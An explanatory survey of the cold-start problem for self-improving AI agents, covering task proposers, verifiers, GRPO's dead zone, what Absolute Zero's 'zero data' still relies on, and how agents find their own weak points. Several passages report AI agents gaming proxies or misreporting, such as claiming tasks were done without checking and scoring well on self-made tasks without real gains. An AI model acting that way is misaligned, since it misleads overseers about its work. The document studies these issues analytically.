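# Cold-start problems for self-improving AI agents: who sets the first task, and how improvement could begin without human task design

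## What the cold-start problem is

A self-improving AI agent is a program with a language model at its core that practises on tasks and then changes itself based on the results. It needs tasks, a way to tell success from failure, and a reason to choose one task over another. In nearly every system so far, people have supplied at least some of these. The cold-start problem is how improvement could begin without that help, when the agent has no tasks, no record of its own performance and no training experience to build on. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, uses the term in this sense. It describes current systems as relying on a human task specification for their first round, and says a fully autonomous system would have to find its own bottlenecks and produce its own practice material. The benchmark does not yet test for that ability.

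An agent that operates a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes might be left without instructions in a program it has barely seen in training, such as Celestia, which displays the night sky. Unfamiliar software is hard for such agents even with instructions. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, dropped from 37% on a general benchmark of computer tasks to 10% on a newer one in scientific software. Today's models are much stronger and would be better at guessing what a program is for, but they would still have to guess what to practise.

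Presumably the agent should practise whatever it does badly, but it starts with no record of what that is. To build one, it needs tasks, because an attempt shows a weakness only if the agent was trying to do something in particular. It also needs a standard for judging each attempt. If the agent drags a slider and the stars drift to the left, nothing in the program marks this as a success or a failure until someone has defined success. So the agent needs to know its weaknesses to choose what to practise, it needs tasks to find those weaknesses, and it needs a standard to judge its attempts, but a standard can only be defined for a task it already has.

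Outside help with one part of this circle can be enough to start it, but some parts are more useful to supply than others. If someone supplies only the standard, as a checker that works for any task the agent might write, the agent can write tasks almost at random, attempt them, and find its weaknesses from the failures. If someone supplies only the tasks, or only a list of weaknesses, the agent still cannot score its attempts. Xue and colleagues accordingly name two obstacles, writing tasks that fit the software and judging long sequences of screenshots and clicks. Their system, ACuRL, needs no separate method for diagnosis because the agent tries each task several times, and its success rates show where it is weak.

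ACuRL starts by letting the agent explore the software without a goal. A model then writes tasks based on recordings of what the agent saw and did. People inspected 144 of these tasks and found 94% of them meaningful and executable, so aimless exploration can apparently take the place of a first task. Exploration doesn't provide a way to judge whether the agent completed a task, so the team built a separate automatic judge, which agreed with human judgements 93% of the time. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving agents that operate phones, argues that nobody can hard-code a check for every possible goal, so checking a result becomes a reasoning problem about as hard as achieving it.

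### Goal, practice and judgement

"Who sets the first task?" combines three questions: who decides what the agent should become good at, who writes the tasks it practises on, and who judges the results. The answers can differ within a single system. In ACuRL, the researchers set the goal by picking six programs, including LibreOffice Writer and the email client Thunderbird, and measured progress on existing benchmarks. A model wrote the practice tasks, and the researchers designed an automatic judge to score the results. Xue and colleagues describe the method as using zero human data, which is fair enough for the practice tasks but would be misleading about the goal.

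*SIMA 2* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds. Gemini generates instructions that suit the current scene, the agent tries to carry them out, and Gemini, in a separate role, scores the attempt. *AgentEvolver* (2025) describes the same situation formally. The agent has no access to the tasks it will eventually face or to how they will be scored, so it generates proxies for both, and training maximises its score on the proxies. If these proxies differ from the real tasks and scoring, the agent could become very good at tasks it made up without improving at anything people wanted, and its own scores would not reveal this.

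In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a similar division. They split the setting of research directions, where people still do much of the work, into two problems, first choosing what is worth evaluating and then verifying it. Their ranking of verifiers from strong to weak applies only to the second problem.

People can also hand over these jobs at different times. *Darwin Mobile Agent* outlines a sequence in which human designers first watch the agent and propose problems it could learn from, an outside model then takes over, and finally the agent does the work itself. While the outside model is in charge, its fixed abilities limit the agent's. Even an agent that wrote and judged all its own tasks might be following someone else's routine of exploring, writing tasks, training and repeating. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly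 Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, find that existing agents mostly depend on fixed, human-designed loops of this kind, and argue that an agent should assess its own abilities, decide what and how to learn, and revise its methods afterwards. *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (2026) goes further, describing current self-evolution as often an illusion. That seems too strong, since a model that writes its own practice tasks has taken over real work, but the criticism of the routine is fair.

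### The parts of an improvement cycle

The starting point is a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. What it learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Chen and colleagues define an agent as a model in a loop with tools and memory, where it observes, acts and continues until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not yet an agent. The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is everything around the model that lets it work as an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code.

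An improvement cycle is one round of choosing tasks, attempting them, checking the results and changing the agent accordingly. The proposer writes the tasks, the solver attempts them, and the verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded. One model often acts as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The verifier may be a code executor, a proof checker, another model, or a check for agreement among several attempts. In self-play, a model learns from tasks or opponents that it or a copy of it produces. For example, the model in Absolute Zero writes its own coding problems, which can be checked by running a program.

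At the end of the round, either the weights or the scaffold can change. ACuRL changes the weights, substantially altering only about 20% of them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) changes the scaffold, starting from a bare one that lacks even a time limit on commands. An agent solves benchmark tasks, then reads the records of its runs in a fresh session and edits its own files. Its instructions don't specify which records to read or what to fix, so it has considerable freedom in diagnosis and repair, but it cannot choose its tasks, which come from the benchmarks.

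### Learning from checked answers

The usual way to change the weights is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model trains on its own attempts and an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this procedure for a model called R1-Zero. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules score each attempt by comparing its final answer with a known one or, for code, by running the program against test cases, and there is also a reward for using the required format. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so, within limits on how far one update can move the model. In 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included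 no examples of worked reasoning, but people supplied the questions and the means of checking the answers, and the base model could already solve some problems of this kind.

"Better" and "worse" need a reference point. Older methods trained a second model, of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that expense by comparing each attempt with the others at the same question, a method it named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt receives a score, its advantage:

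advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards on that question contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 are right, so the model can learn only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that the strength of the learning signal scales with the spread of rewards within the group.

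With a large stock of questions, this is a manageable engineering problem. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every question that the model's attempts all get right or all get wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the trained model's score from 42 to 50 points on the same competition. But the team had about 17,000 problems to draw on, collected from the web and competition sites.

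An agent at a cold start has no such stock, and most of what it tries in an unfamiliar program will probably fail. If its chance of success on a task is 1%, 16 independent attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model practically never solves in a group of attempts. On the paper's hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems within 16 tries. The proposed remedy is to give the model the opening of a worked solution, so it requires that someone already has one.

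The zero comes from the scoring rule, not from failure itself. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) drops the group average and scores every right attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, so 16 failures push the model away from all 16 answers. The paper proves that, for small steps, this push raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds, as long as success was already possible and changing the weights can affect its probability. This is of limited help in a cold start, because 16 wrong answers give little information about the right one, and something still has to mark them as wrong.

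DeepSeek uses "cold start" in a different sense. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company gathered thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained R1 on them before reinforcement learning began. It calls these examples "cold-start data". They correct poor style in a system that already has questions to work on and a way to check its answers. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) uses the term for an agent that begins with an empty memory. That agent receives a ready-made stream of tasks, and a verifier it cannot see picks out the failed attempts for it to learn from.

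### Earlier versions of the problem

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than any of these systems. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could outdo any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument begins with a machine that is already very capable and leaves open how a weaker one would get started. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that earlier stage in the early 2000s with the notion of "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and acknowledged a chicken-and-egg difficulty in relying on an AI's intelligence to help build it. Yudkowsky expected a young system to work at first on small parts of itself, against clear measures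 of performance that its programmers supplied. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change would help, likewise needs a prior statement of what counts as help.)

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) made practice tasks a subject in their own right. The paper's example is a game in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. In the researchers' view, AI research at the time resembled the one-player game, because once agents mastered an environment, researchers had to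 build another. They called this the "problem problem", meaning the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments for agents to adapt to.

Leibo and colleagues answered that agents which compete or cooperate keep setting each other new challenges. This explains well where an endless supply of tasks could come from, at least in games like Go, but it helps less with how the process starts. A second player in Go supplies new tasks, but the rules already determine who wins. Leibo and colleagues also point out that learning and evolution refine useful behaviour once it exists, while complex behaviour is extremely unlikely to arise spontaneously. The dead zone in group-scored training is a modern case of the same difficulty.

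Compilers are a well-understood example of a system that appears to start itself. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and programmers often write one in the language it translates. Tim Hart and Mike Levin did this for the language Lisp at MIT in 1962. To translate their compiler for the first time, they ran it inside an existing Lisp interpreter, a program that executes Lisp code directly, and gave it its own source code as input. This produced a compiler that could run without the interpreter. Programmers call this process bootstrapping, and it usually has an outside first stage, such as an interpreter, a compiler in another language, or a person who translates the code by hand. That first stage can have lasting effects. For example, a malicious compiler can insert a hidden back door into the next compiler, which inserts it into the one after, while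 the source code looks clean throughout.

The comparison breaks down because the agent left alone with Celestia has no standard of success to test itself against. Hart and Levin needed outside help only with the first tool, since the definition of Lisp already specified what a correct translation was and they could test their compiler against it.

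## What people still supply in systems said to start from nothing

Researchers have described several self-improving systems as using "zero data". The best known, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025), trained a language model on Python puzzles that the model wrote for itself, without practice questions or answers from people. Like Hart and Levin's compiler, the system still had a first stage supplied from outside, and its design is simple enough that we can list nearly everything people put into it.

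### How Absolute Zero works

Each puzzle involves a program, an input, and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the list and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the 6 and finds an input that produces it. Any such input is correct, even if it differs from the original, so a list containing only the number 6 would also pass. In an induction task, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and writes the program. Many programs could fit the same examples, so the solver also gets a short message about what the program does.

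The same model acts as proposer. For deduction and abduction, it sees six earlier examples, is told to produce something different, and writes a program and one input. A code executor then runs the program to compute the output. The task is valid if the program returns something without an error, gives the same output when run again, and uses none of 15 banned Python modules, such as those for random numbers, dates and starting other processes. For induction, the model takes a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs and the message. The solver sees five of the resulting pairs, and its program has to work on the other five, so it can't succeed by listing the answers it has seen.

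The proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own question, because Python computes it. This is close to the favourable case in which someone supplies a checker for any task the agent might write, but the checker here covers only deterministic programs and these three formats.

In each of 500 training steps, the model writes and solves a batch of tasks of every type. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer for tasks that the solver sometimes fails. Both roles are penalised for badly formatted responses. Unlike GRPO, Absolute Zero compares each response's reward with the average for the same role and task type, which gives six averages. Training then uses the responses from both roles to update a single set of weights.

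### The first example and the first buffer

The proposer had no earlier examples to work from at the start, so the researchers supplied one, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The base model used this example to write new programs with inputs. The executor threw out the invalid ones, and the rest went into a buffer that supplied examples for later prompts. The stage ended when the buffer held four batches of tasks, or 256 with a batch size of 64, and the model had written a matching set of induction tasks. The model's weights did not change during this stage, so whatever skill went into the first few hundred tasks came from pretraining.

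Zhao and colleagues say that the base model could have started without even the identity function. A side experiment suggests at least that the content of the first buffer matters little. They filled it with problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and otherwise trained as before. Coding scores were higher early on but levelled off at about the same level, and mathematics scores ended up lower than with the model's own tasks.

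The prompt contains a lot of information about what a good task looks like, while the identity function contains almost none. The prompt specifies programs that require "deep algorithmic reasoning" and keep track of changing values over several steps. It lists trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming, recursion and backtracking as suggestions, which is roughly the syllabus of a university algorithms course. It also describes the puzzle as an I.Q. test and limits running time to ten seconds. So the model chose which programs to write, but a person had already specified in some detail what kind of program would be worth writing.

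### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they used for training. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Llama is a family from Meta, and "7B" means seven billion weights.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
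|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (general) | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

These were small models even in 2025, and their scores are now mainly interesting as a comparison with training on human data. The 7B coder model scored 50.4, beating the previous best among comparable 7B models, 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 curated questions. That comparison somewhat favours Absolute Zero because the two systems started from different base models. Using the same general Qwen model as Open-Reasoner-Zero, Absolute Zero scored 46.8. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human-written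 problems did better than either 7B version. Still, a model trained on its own Python puzzles came within two points of one trained on 57,000 questions from people, and much of its gain was in a subject it hadn't trained on.

The 7B and 14B coder models started with almost the same overall score, but the larger one gained three points more. Their pretrained weights evidently differed in a way that affected how much each model could improve but didn't show in the starting scores. One plausible explanation is that training partly drew out abilities the base models already had but rarely used. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, cites findings from the same period that Qwen models could improve even with spurious rewards. Llama's small gain fits this explanation, although Llama was also much weaker to begin with.

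Wingard's own experiment, a course project by three people over about five days, used a less capable proposer, a 3B model. The team restricted the tasks to one family of modular arithmetic problems and limited the size of the numbers so that the model could solve about a quarter of the starting problems. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the run. But the model did not learn to format its proposals correctly until around step 180 of 200, and whenever a proposal was badly formatted, the solver practised on a problem prepared in advance. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the prepared problems. In effect, the team had to choose the subject, the difficulty and much of the practice material, all of which the original system had left to the model.

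Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time, using the general 7B model. Its overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 with deduction tasks alone, and to 45.4 when they trained the solver but not the proposer. On these figures, the researchers' choice of three task types added 3.5 points and training the model to propose better tasks added 1.4. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that the human design contributed at least as much as what the model learned about setting tasks.

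### What "zero data" excludes

Before the model wrote its first puzzle, people had supplied:

- a base model pretrained on human writing and code
- prompts for proposing and solving tasks
- the three task types
- the executor, with its rules for valid tasks and right answers
- the reward rule and the training settings
- the identity function
- the benchmarks for measuring progress
- the computers, and the decision to use them for this (Wingard puts the original 7B run at about 60 hours on four A800 graphics processors)

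The abstract of the first version of *Absolute Zero* ruled out "any external data". The NeurIPS conference version narrows this to "any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on another model's output. The narrower wording is better. It excludes practice questions, reference answers and worked solutions, whether they come from people or from a stronger model. On a very strict reading it also excludes the identity function, but it excludes nothing else on the list above. Pretraining is the largest omission, since the "data" in "zero data" refers only to data for the reinforcement learning stage.

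This still saves people from having to collect 57,000 questions, but it doesn't show how to shorten the rest of the list. Other systems with similar labels have removed different items. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses no training data, but its experiments rely on a reward model, a separate model that scores responses by how preferable they are. The paper acknowledges that the quality of this model's judgement limits the result where no verifiable answer exists. *G-Zero* (2026) also removes the outside judge, though it still starts from a pretrained model. Its proposer looks for the model's blind spots and writes hints, and a single internal signal measures both how hard a question is and how informative the hint is.

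The most radical attempt, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), also drops pretraining and starts with two networks whose weights are random. A generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a simple machine runs them to produce sequences of bytes, and a learner practises predicting the next byte. The generator earns more reward for sequences that push the learner further in the direction of its recent improvement. Neither network trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improve steadily as the computing budget grows. Progress was much slower with random programs in the same language and no learning generator, so the choice of practice material mattered.

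Even here, people made many of the design choices. Cowsik and colleagues chose the machine and designed it so that every program runs. They first considered rewarding sequences for being hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by adding random bytes, so they tried several alternatives at small scale and picked the one that worked. Because training on synthetic data gave them no obvious way to choose settings such as the learning rate, they chose these by measuring prediction error on web text and DNA, which they acknowledge lets in a little information from natural data. The resulting model predicts bytes and is far from being an agent that could be left alone with Celestia. The system depends much less on human text than Absolute Zero does, but just as much on human judgement about how to set up the learning.

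### Who makes the decisions during learning

Liu and van der Schaar offer a way to describe this judgement, based on the psychology of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They want agents to take over three jobs: metacognitive knowledge (of their own abilities, what tasks demand and which learning strategies work), metacognitive planning and metacognitive evaluation. Each job is intrinsic if the agent does it and extrinsic if a person does it or has built a fixed mechanism to do it.

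By this standard, Absolute Zero is mostly extrinsic. A fixed rule estimates the difficulty of each task from eight attempts. The proposer's prompt contains earlier programs but doesn't record which ones the model failed, so the model has no explicit information about its weaknesses to reason about. Planning is mixed, because the model picks the programs but the researchers fixed the task types, their proportions and the training method. The researchers also did almost all the evaluation of how the model learned, between runs. They tried a fourth task type, in which the solver predicts an error message, and dropped it because it made no noticeable difference. When they had the model build new programs out of old ones, it often just returned the old program's result. They also found that removing comments from the programs hurt performance, apparently because the comments contained hints that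 made some hard tasks solvable.

The amount of human data an agent uses and the amount of human control over its learning can therefore vary independently. An agent with a library of human-written textbooks, free to decide what to read, when to test itself and when to give up on a method, would use far more human data than Absolute Zero but control far more of its own learning. STaR, a method from 2022, relies heavily on people for both data and control. It trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer, but people supply the questions and answers, and a fixed procedure determines everything else. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its own next task, but its learning procedure is also fixed.

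Liu and van der Schaar expect extrinsic mechanisms to fail in two situations. When the agent moves to a new domain, a routine that suited the old one may no longer work. A method that relies on checkable answers, for example, is little help in learning fine motor skills. The agent may also outgrow a fixed mechanism, as when it becomes better at solving problems than at judging its solutions. Both seem likely enough, but the evidence that intrinsic control works better is thin. It consists mainly of a few case studies, and Liu and van der Schaar describe the advantage as a hypothesis that needs systematic testing. They also note that language models are often wrong about their own abilities, which would make them bad at directing their own learning. They knew of few if any systems that tried to revise how they learn, though *Hyperagents* (2026) has since described agents that do so by editing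 their own code.

Liu and van der Schaar raise the obvious objection to the distinction, that a process may not really be intrinsic if a person programmed the agent to reflect and plan. They accept that people start every agent, but argue that the process is intrinsic if the agent, rather than an external mechanism, makes the decisions that shape learning once it is under way.

An outside origin does not seem to rule out intrinsic control. If it did, no agent could have it, and arguably no person either, since nobody designs their own upbringing. But it is less clear what counts as making a decision during learning. The person who wrote Absolute Zero's prompt is absent during training, yet their sentence recommending dynamic programming is in the prompt every time the model proposes a program for a deduction or abduction task. One way to sharpen the test is to hold the human design fixed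 and consider what would change if the agent's judgement were different. In Absolute Zero, a model with other preferences would have written different programs, but it would still have practised deduction, abduction and induction in equal amounts for 500 steps. So the model chose the programs, within the limits of the prompt, but not the task types.

Liu and van der Schaar don't recommend handing everything to the agent. An agent in full control might get stuck in a loop of unproductive practice, or improve in ways that conflict with human values. Full human control would make people the bottleneck. They propose sharing the work and describe three possible arrangements:

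- Under shared responsibility, people and agents oversee learning together, and each does the parts it is better at.
- Under hierarchical guidance, people set the broad objectives and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.
- Under gradual handoff, people begin in control and give it up as the agent's abilities and trustworthiness improve. The sequence in *Darwin Mobile Agent* is an example.

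Absolute Zero resembles hierarchical guidance, although its tight limits left the agent little to manage. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that such systems still need oversight, after their Llama model produced a few worrying lines of reasoning.

### How few systems close the loop

Absolute Zero is fairly typical in its reliance on people. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test or a reward model drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the work they survey in the middle group and find few closed loops, though they don't give a count for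 each group.

They single out A-Evolve-Training as the closest published system to a closed loop. It ran the whole post-training process (the training that follows pretraining) for a 30B model. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, analyzed the results and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its development score was rising without any improvement on the external measure, and it began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. In Liu and van der Schaar's terms, this is metacognitive evaluation, which Absolute Zero's researchers did themselves. People still set A-Evolve-Training's objective and the range of options it could choose from.

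Chen and colleagues point out that their classification takes the objective as given. They call a loop closed when nobody reviews the improvements, even if a person chose what counts as an improvement. Their survey is a sample classified by one person, and it leaves out work that the leading AI companies have not published. Closed loops may be more common inside those companies than the published papers suggest.

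### An inventory for other systems

What people supplied to Absolute Zero can serve as a checklist for any system whose makers say it started from nothing. The last column shows why most of the questions can't be answered from the label "zero data".

| Item | Question to ask | Absolute Zero | Does "zero data" exclude human help with this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | What did the model learn from before its first cycle? | Human text and code, through pretraining | No |
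| Practice tasks | Who wrote them? | The model | Yes |
| Answers and worked solutions | Where did they come from? | Python computed the answers, and the model wrote its own reasoning | Yes |
| Stronger models | Did one write tasks, give demonstrations or grade attempts? | No | Only "distillation data", in the later wording |
| Kinds of task | Who decided what form a task could take? | The researchers chose three | No |
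| Prompts | How closely do they describe a good task? | In detail, with suggested topics | No |
| Seed | What example or environment came first? | One identity function | Only on a strict reading |
| Verifier | What decides success, and who built it? | A Python executor with human-written rules | No |
| Rewards and settings | Who chose them, and by what measure? | The researchers, after trying alternatives | No |
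| Learning method | Can the agent change how it learns? | No | No |
| Measure of progress | Who chose the final tests? | The researchers, from existing benchmarks | No |
| Goal and resources | Who decided to run the system, for what purpose and for how long? | The researchers | No |

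## How an agent can find its own weak points

The proposer in Absolute Zero can't aim its practice at its weaknesses. To do that, an agent needs evidence of where it fails. This evidence can come from a benchmark that people wrote, transcripts of the agent's past work, probe tasks that it writes and scores itself, or its own estimates of what it can't do. These sources are listed from most outside help to least. An agent at a cold start has no benchmark or transcripts, so it has to rely on probe tasks and its own estimates.

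### What a failed attempt can mean

Suppose an agent has tried ten tasks in KAlgebra, a program for calculating and plotting graphs, and failed them all. The obvious response is more practice in KAlgebra. A look at the ten attempts might suggest something else:

| Attempts | What happened | How to check | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent opened menu after menu and never found how to draw a 3D graph | Confirm that a known solution passes | Missing skill | Practise simpler tasks with 3D graphs |
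| 3 | The agent gave the right number but left out a prefix that the scorer expects | Compare the number alone with the answer | Format error | State the format in the task, or change the scorer |
| 2 | The window froze and clicks did nothing | Repeat the clicks in a fresh copy of the program | Broken tool | Restart the program and run the attempts again |
| 1 | The task required a function that KAlgebra doesn't have | Look for the function in the manual | Faulty task | Delete or rewrite the task |

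After these repairs, three attempts count as successes, one task is removed, and two need another run. The agent then has three to five successes out of nine, and the only skill it clearly needs to practise is 3D graphs. If it had trained on all ten tasks, three would have been calculations it can already do and one would have been impossible.

The numbers are invented, but Xue and colleagues had to deal with all of these causes in ACuRL, their system for adapting agents to unfamiliar software. In KAlgebra and Celestia, the official scorer often rejected correct answers because of their format, so the team had a language model grade those tasks. Most invalid generated tasks were ambiguous, left out information or required a missing function. The software that runs the practice environments also has to detect and restart any that fail.

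### Reading failures on a benchmark

A benchmark supplies the tasks, the answers and the scoring, so the agent only has to interpret the failures. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent does this when improving a separate, smaller model. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, received a base model, one of seven benchmarks, one graphics processor and ten hours. After each training run, it had to save 15 random test examples with the model's answers and scores, describe the main kinds of failure, and attribute each to the data, the training or the prompt layout.

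The agent's strategy changed over the ten hours. In the first two, it ran the untrained model, matched its prompts and templates to the benchmark's, and looked for similar data. Across all the runs, it based plans on the untrained model's results 18 times in those two hours and never afterwards. Once the format was stable, the agent began making data for the remaining errors. It synthesised new examples 19 times in the first two hours, 40 in the next two and 36 in the following two. Towards the end, it spent more time on the cases its best model still got wrong and tested more often on the full benchmark instead of a sample.

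This order makes sense, because a model that answers in the wrong format fails almost everything, which hides its other weaknesses. The early fixes also improved scores more often, in 7 of the 31 rounds with template changes and 8 of the 26 with benchmark-like data, compared with only 1 of the 35 with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are only associations, and the early fixes started from a model with a lot of room to improve.

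Yu and colleagues also removed the instructions and scripts for the evaluation step. The overall score for one 4B model fell from 32.6 to 24.0. On a health benchmark, the agent without them kept the same data and tried new random seeds, while the full version wrote examples for the specific things the model got wrong. But without the scripts, evaluation commands also failed three times as often, so poorer diagnosis probably explains only part of the drop. And even the full system averaged 26.9 across four base models, compared with 51.1 for the versions that the models' own developers had trained. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own program, also uses benchmark logs to choose what to change.)

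An agent that relies on a benchmark will find only the weaknesses that the benchmark covers. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in image generators. Its system diagnoses a generator, writes training prompts that target the weaknesses it finds, and repeats. When the diagnosis used GenEval, which tests things like the number, colour and position of objects, one generator reached 0.887 on GenEval but averaged only 66.5 over five benchmarks. With a broader test set that the system wrote itself, the same generator scored 0.859 on GenEval and averaged 71.3. A broader existing benchmark did almost as well, with an average of 70.9, so coverage seems to matter more than who wrote the test.

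### When more data is the wrong repair

*ABot-ER* (2026) describes a 9B model that answers questions for robots, such as where to grasp an object, along with an engine that revises the model's training data after each round of tests. A program sorts the errors by fixed rules, a language-model agent proposes a cause, and other programs check the revised data before it enters training. The engine distinguishes five faults:

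- If the training data has no examples of a skill, the engine adds some.
- If examples contradict each other, it corrects them.
- If good examples are too rare, it raises their share of the training data.
- If the labels don't match the output format that the benchmark expects, it rebuilds the labels and adds nothing.
- If test material has leaked into the training data, the score means nothing, and the engine removes the source.

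Pointing at objects involved more than one of these. At first the examples seemed too rare, and increasing their share raised the average pointing score from 50.6 to 57.4. But on one test, which requires eight points on a target, the score still varied by 45 points between versions of the model saved during a single run. The examples used three incompatible coordinate formats, and some marked the end of a movement instead of the object itself. After both problems were corrected, the variation fell to 3.5 points, with scores between 64.5 and 68.0. The corrections were made together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, but adding more data of the same kind would have added more contradictions.

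In another case, the score was wrong. The model got 100 on a test of household planning, which triggered an audit because two related tests showed no comparable improvement. A program had calculated the score when only 12 of the 300 episodes had finished, and all 12 happened to succeed. The correct score was 27, and even that was unusable because the training data contained solutions from the test. An engine that investigated only low scores would have concluded that the model needed no more help with planning.

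Much of the judgement in this engine came from people. Experts reviewed the agent's diagnoses in the first rounds, and their decisions became fixed rules for later rounds. The team also kept setting the share of each kind of data by hand.

### Reading transcripts of earlier work

Transcripts from an agent already in use could show weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but ordinary transcripts aren't labeled as successes or failures. Some problems are visible anyway, as when an agent keeps repeating a click that does nothing. A reader with only the transcript could easily mistake others for completed tasks. For example, Xue and colleagues went through their best agent's failures and found that in 30% of them, it had announced that it was done without checking the result.

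In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an easier version of this kind of diagnosis, in which transcripts of benchmark tasks included the scorer's verdict. The model under study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted 24 tasks in areas such as software, science and office work, six times each. Claude Opus 5 read the 144 transcripts and listed 125 behaviours that could also appear in a different task. One was settling a conflict between two sources by comparing their dates, without checking whether one explicitly replaced the other. Of the 125, 86 had made an attempt fail, 20 were detours from which the attempt recovered, and 19 came from points where every attempt took the right approach but a tempting alternative would have failed. Claude recorded crashes and faulty tasks separately, so they didn't count as weaknesses. Without verdicts, the detours would probably have been the easiest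 to find.

Five agents then tried to write new tasks aimed at the same weaknesses. For each new task, an agent had 45 minutes and the six transcripts of one original task, but not Claude's list. A new task counted as useful for training if DeepSeek solved it in one to four of six attempts. Depending on the agent, 14.6% to 25.0% of the tasks met this condition. The full score also accounted for defects, such as merely rewording the original task, and for how many of the listed behaviours the new task brought out. No agent scored above 0.184 out of 1. With 180 minutes and a higher reasoning setting, the best of them, Kimi K3, reached 0.541.

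Difficulty was the main obstacle. Tasks of suitable difficulty with no disqualifying defects scored an average of 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the agent, for bringing out the listed behaviours. A task got full marks if it covered 60% of the list. These scores may overstate the agents' skill at diagnosis. Luo and colleagues found that the behaviour an agent said it was targeting often failed to appear, while others it hadn't targeted did. An agent could get that result by keeping much of the original task's structure, without understanding the weakness.

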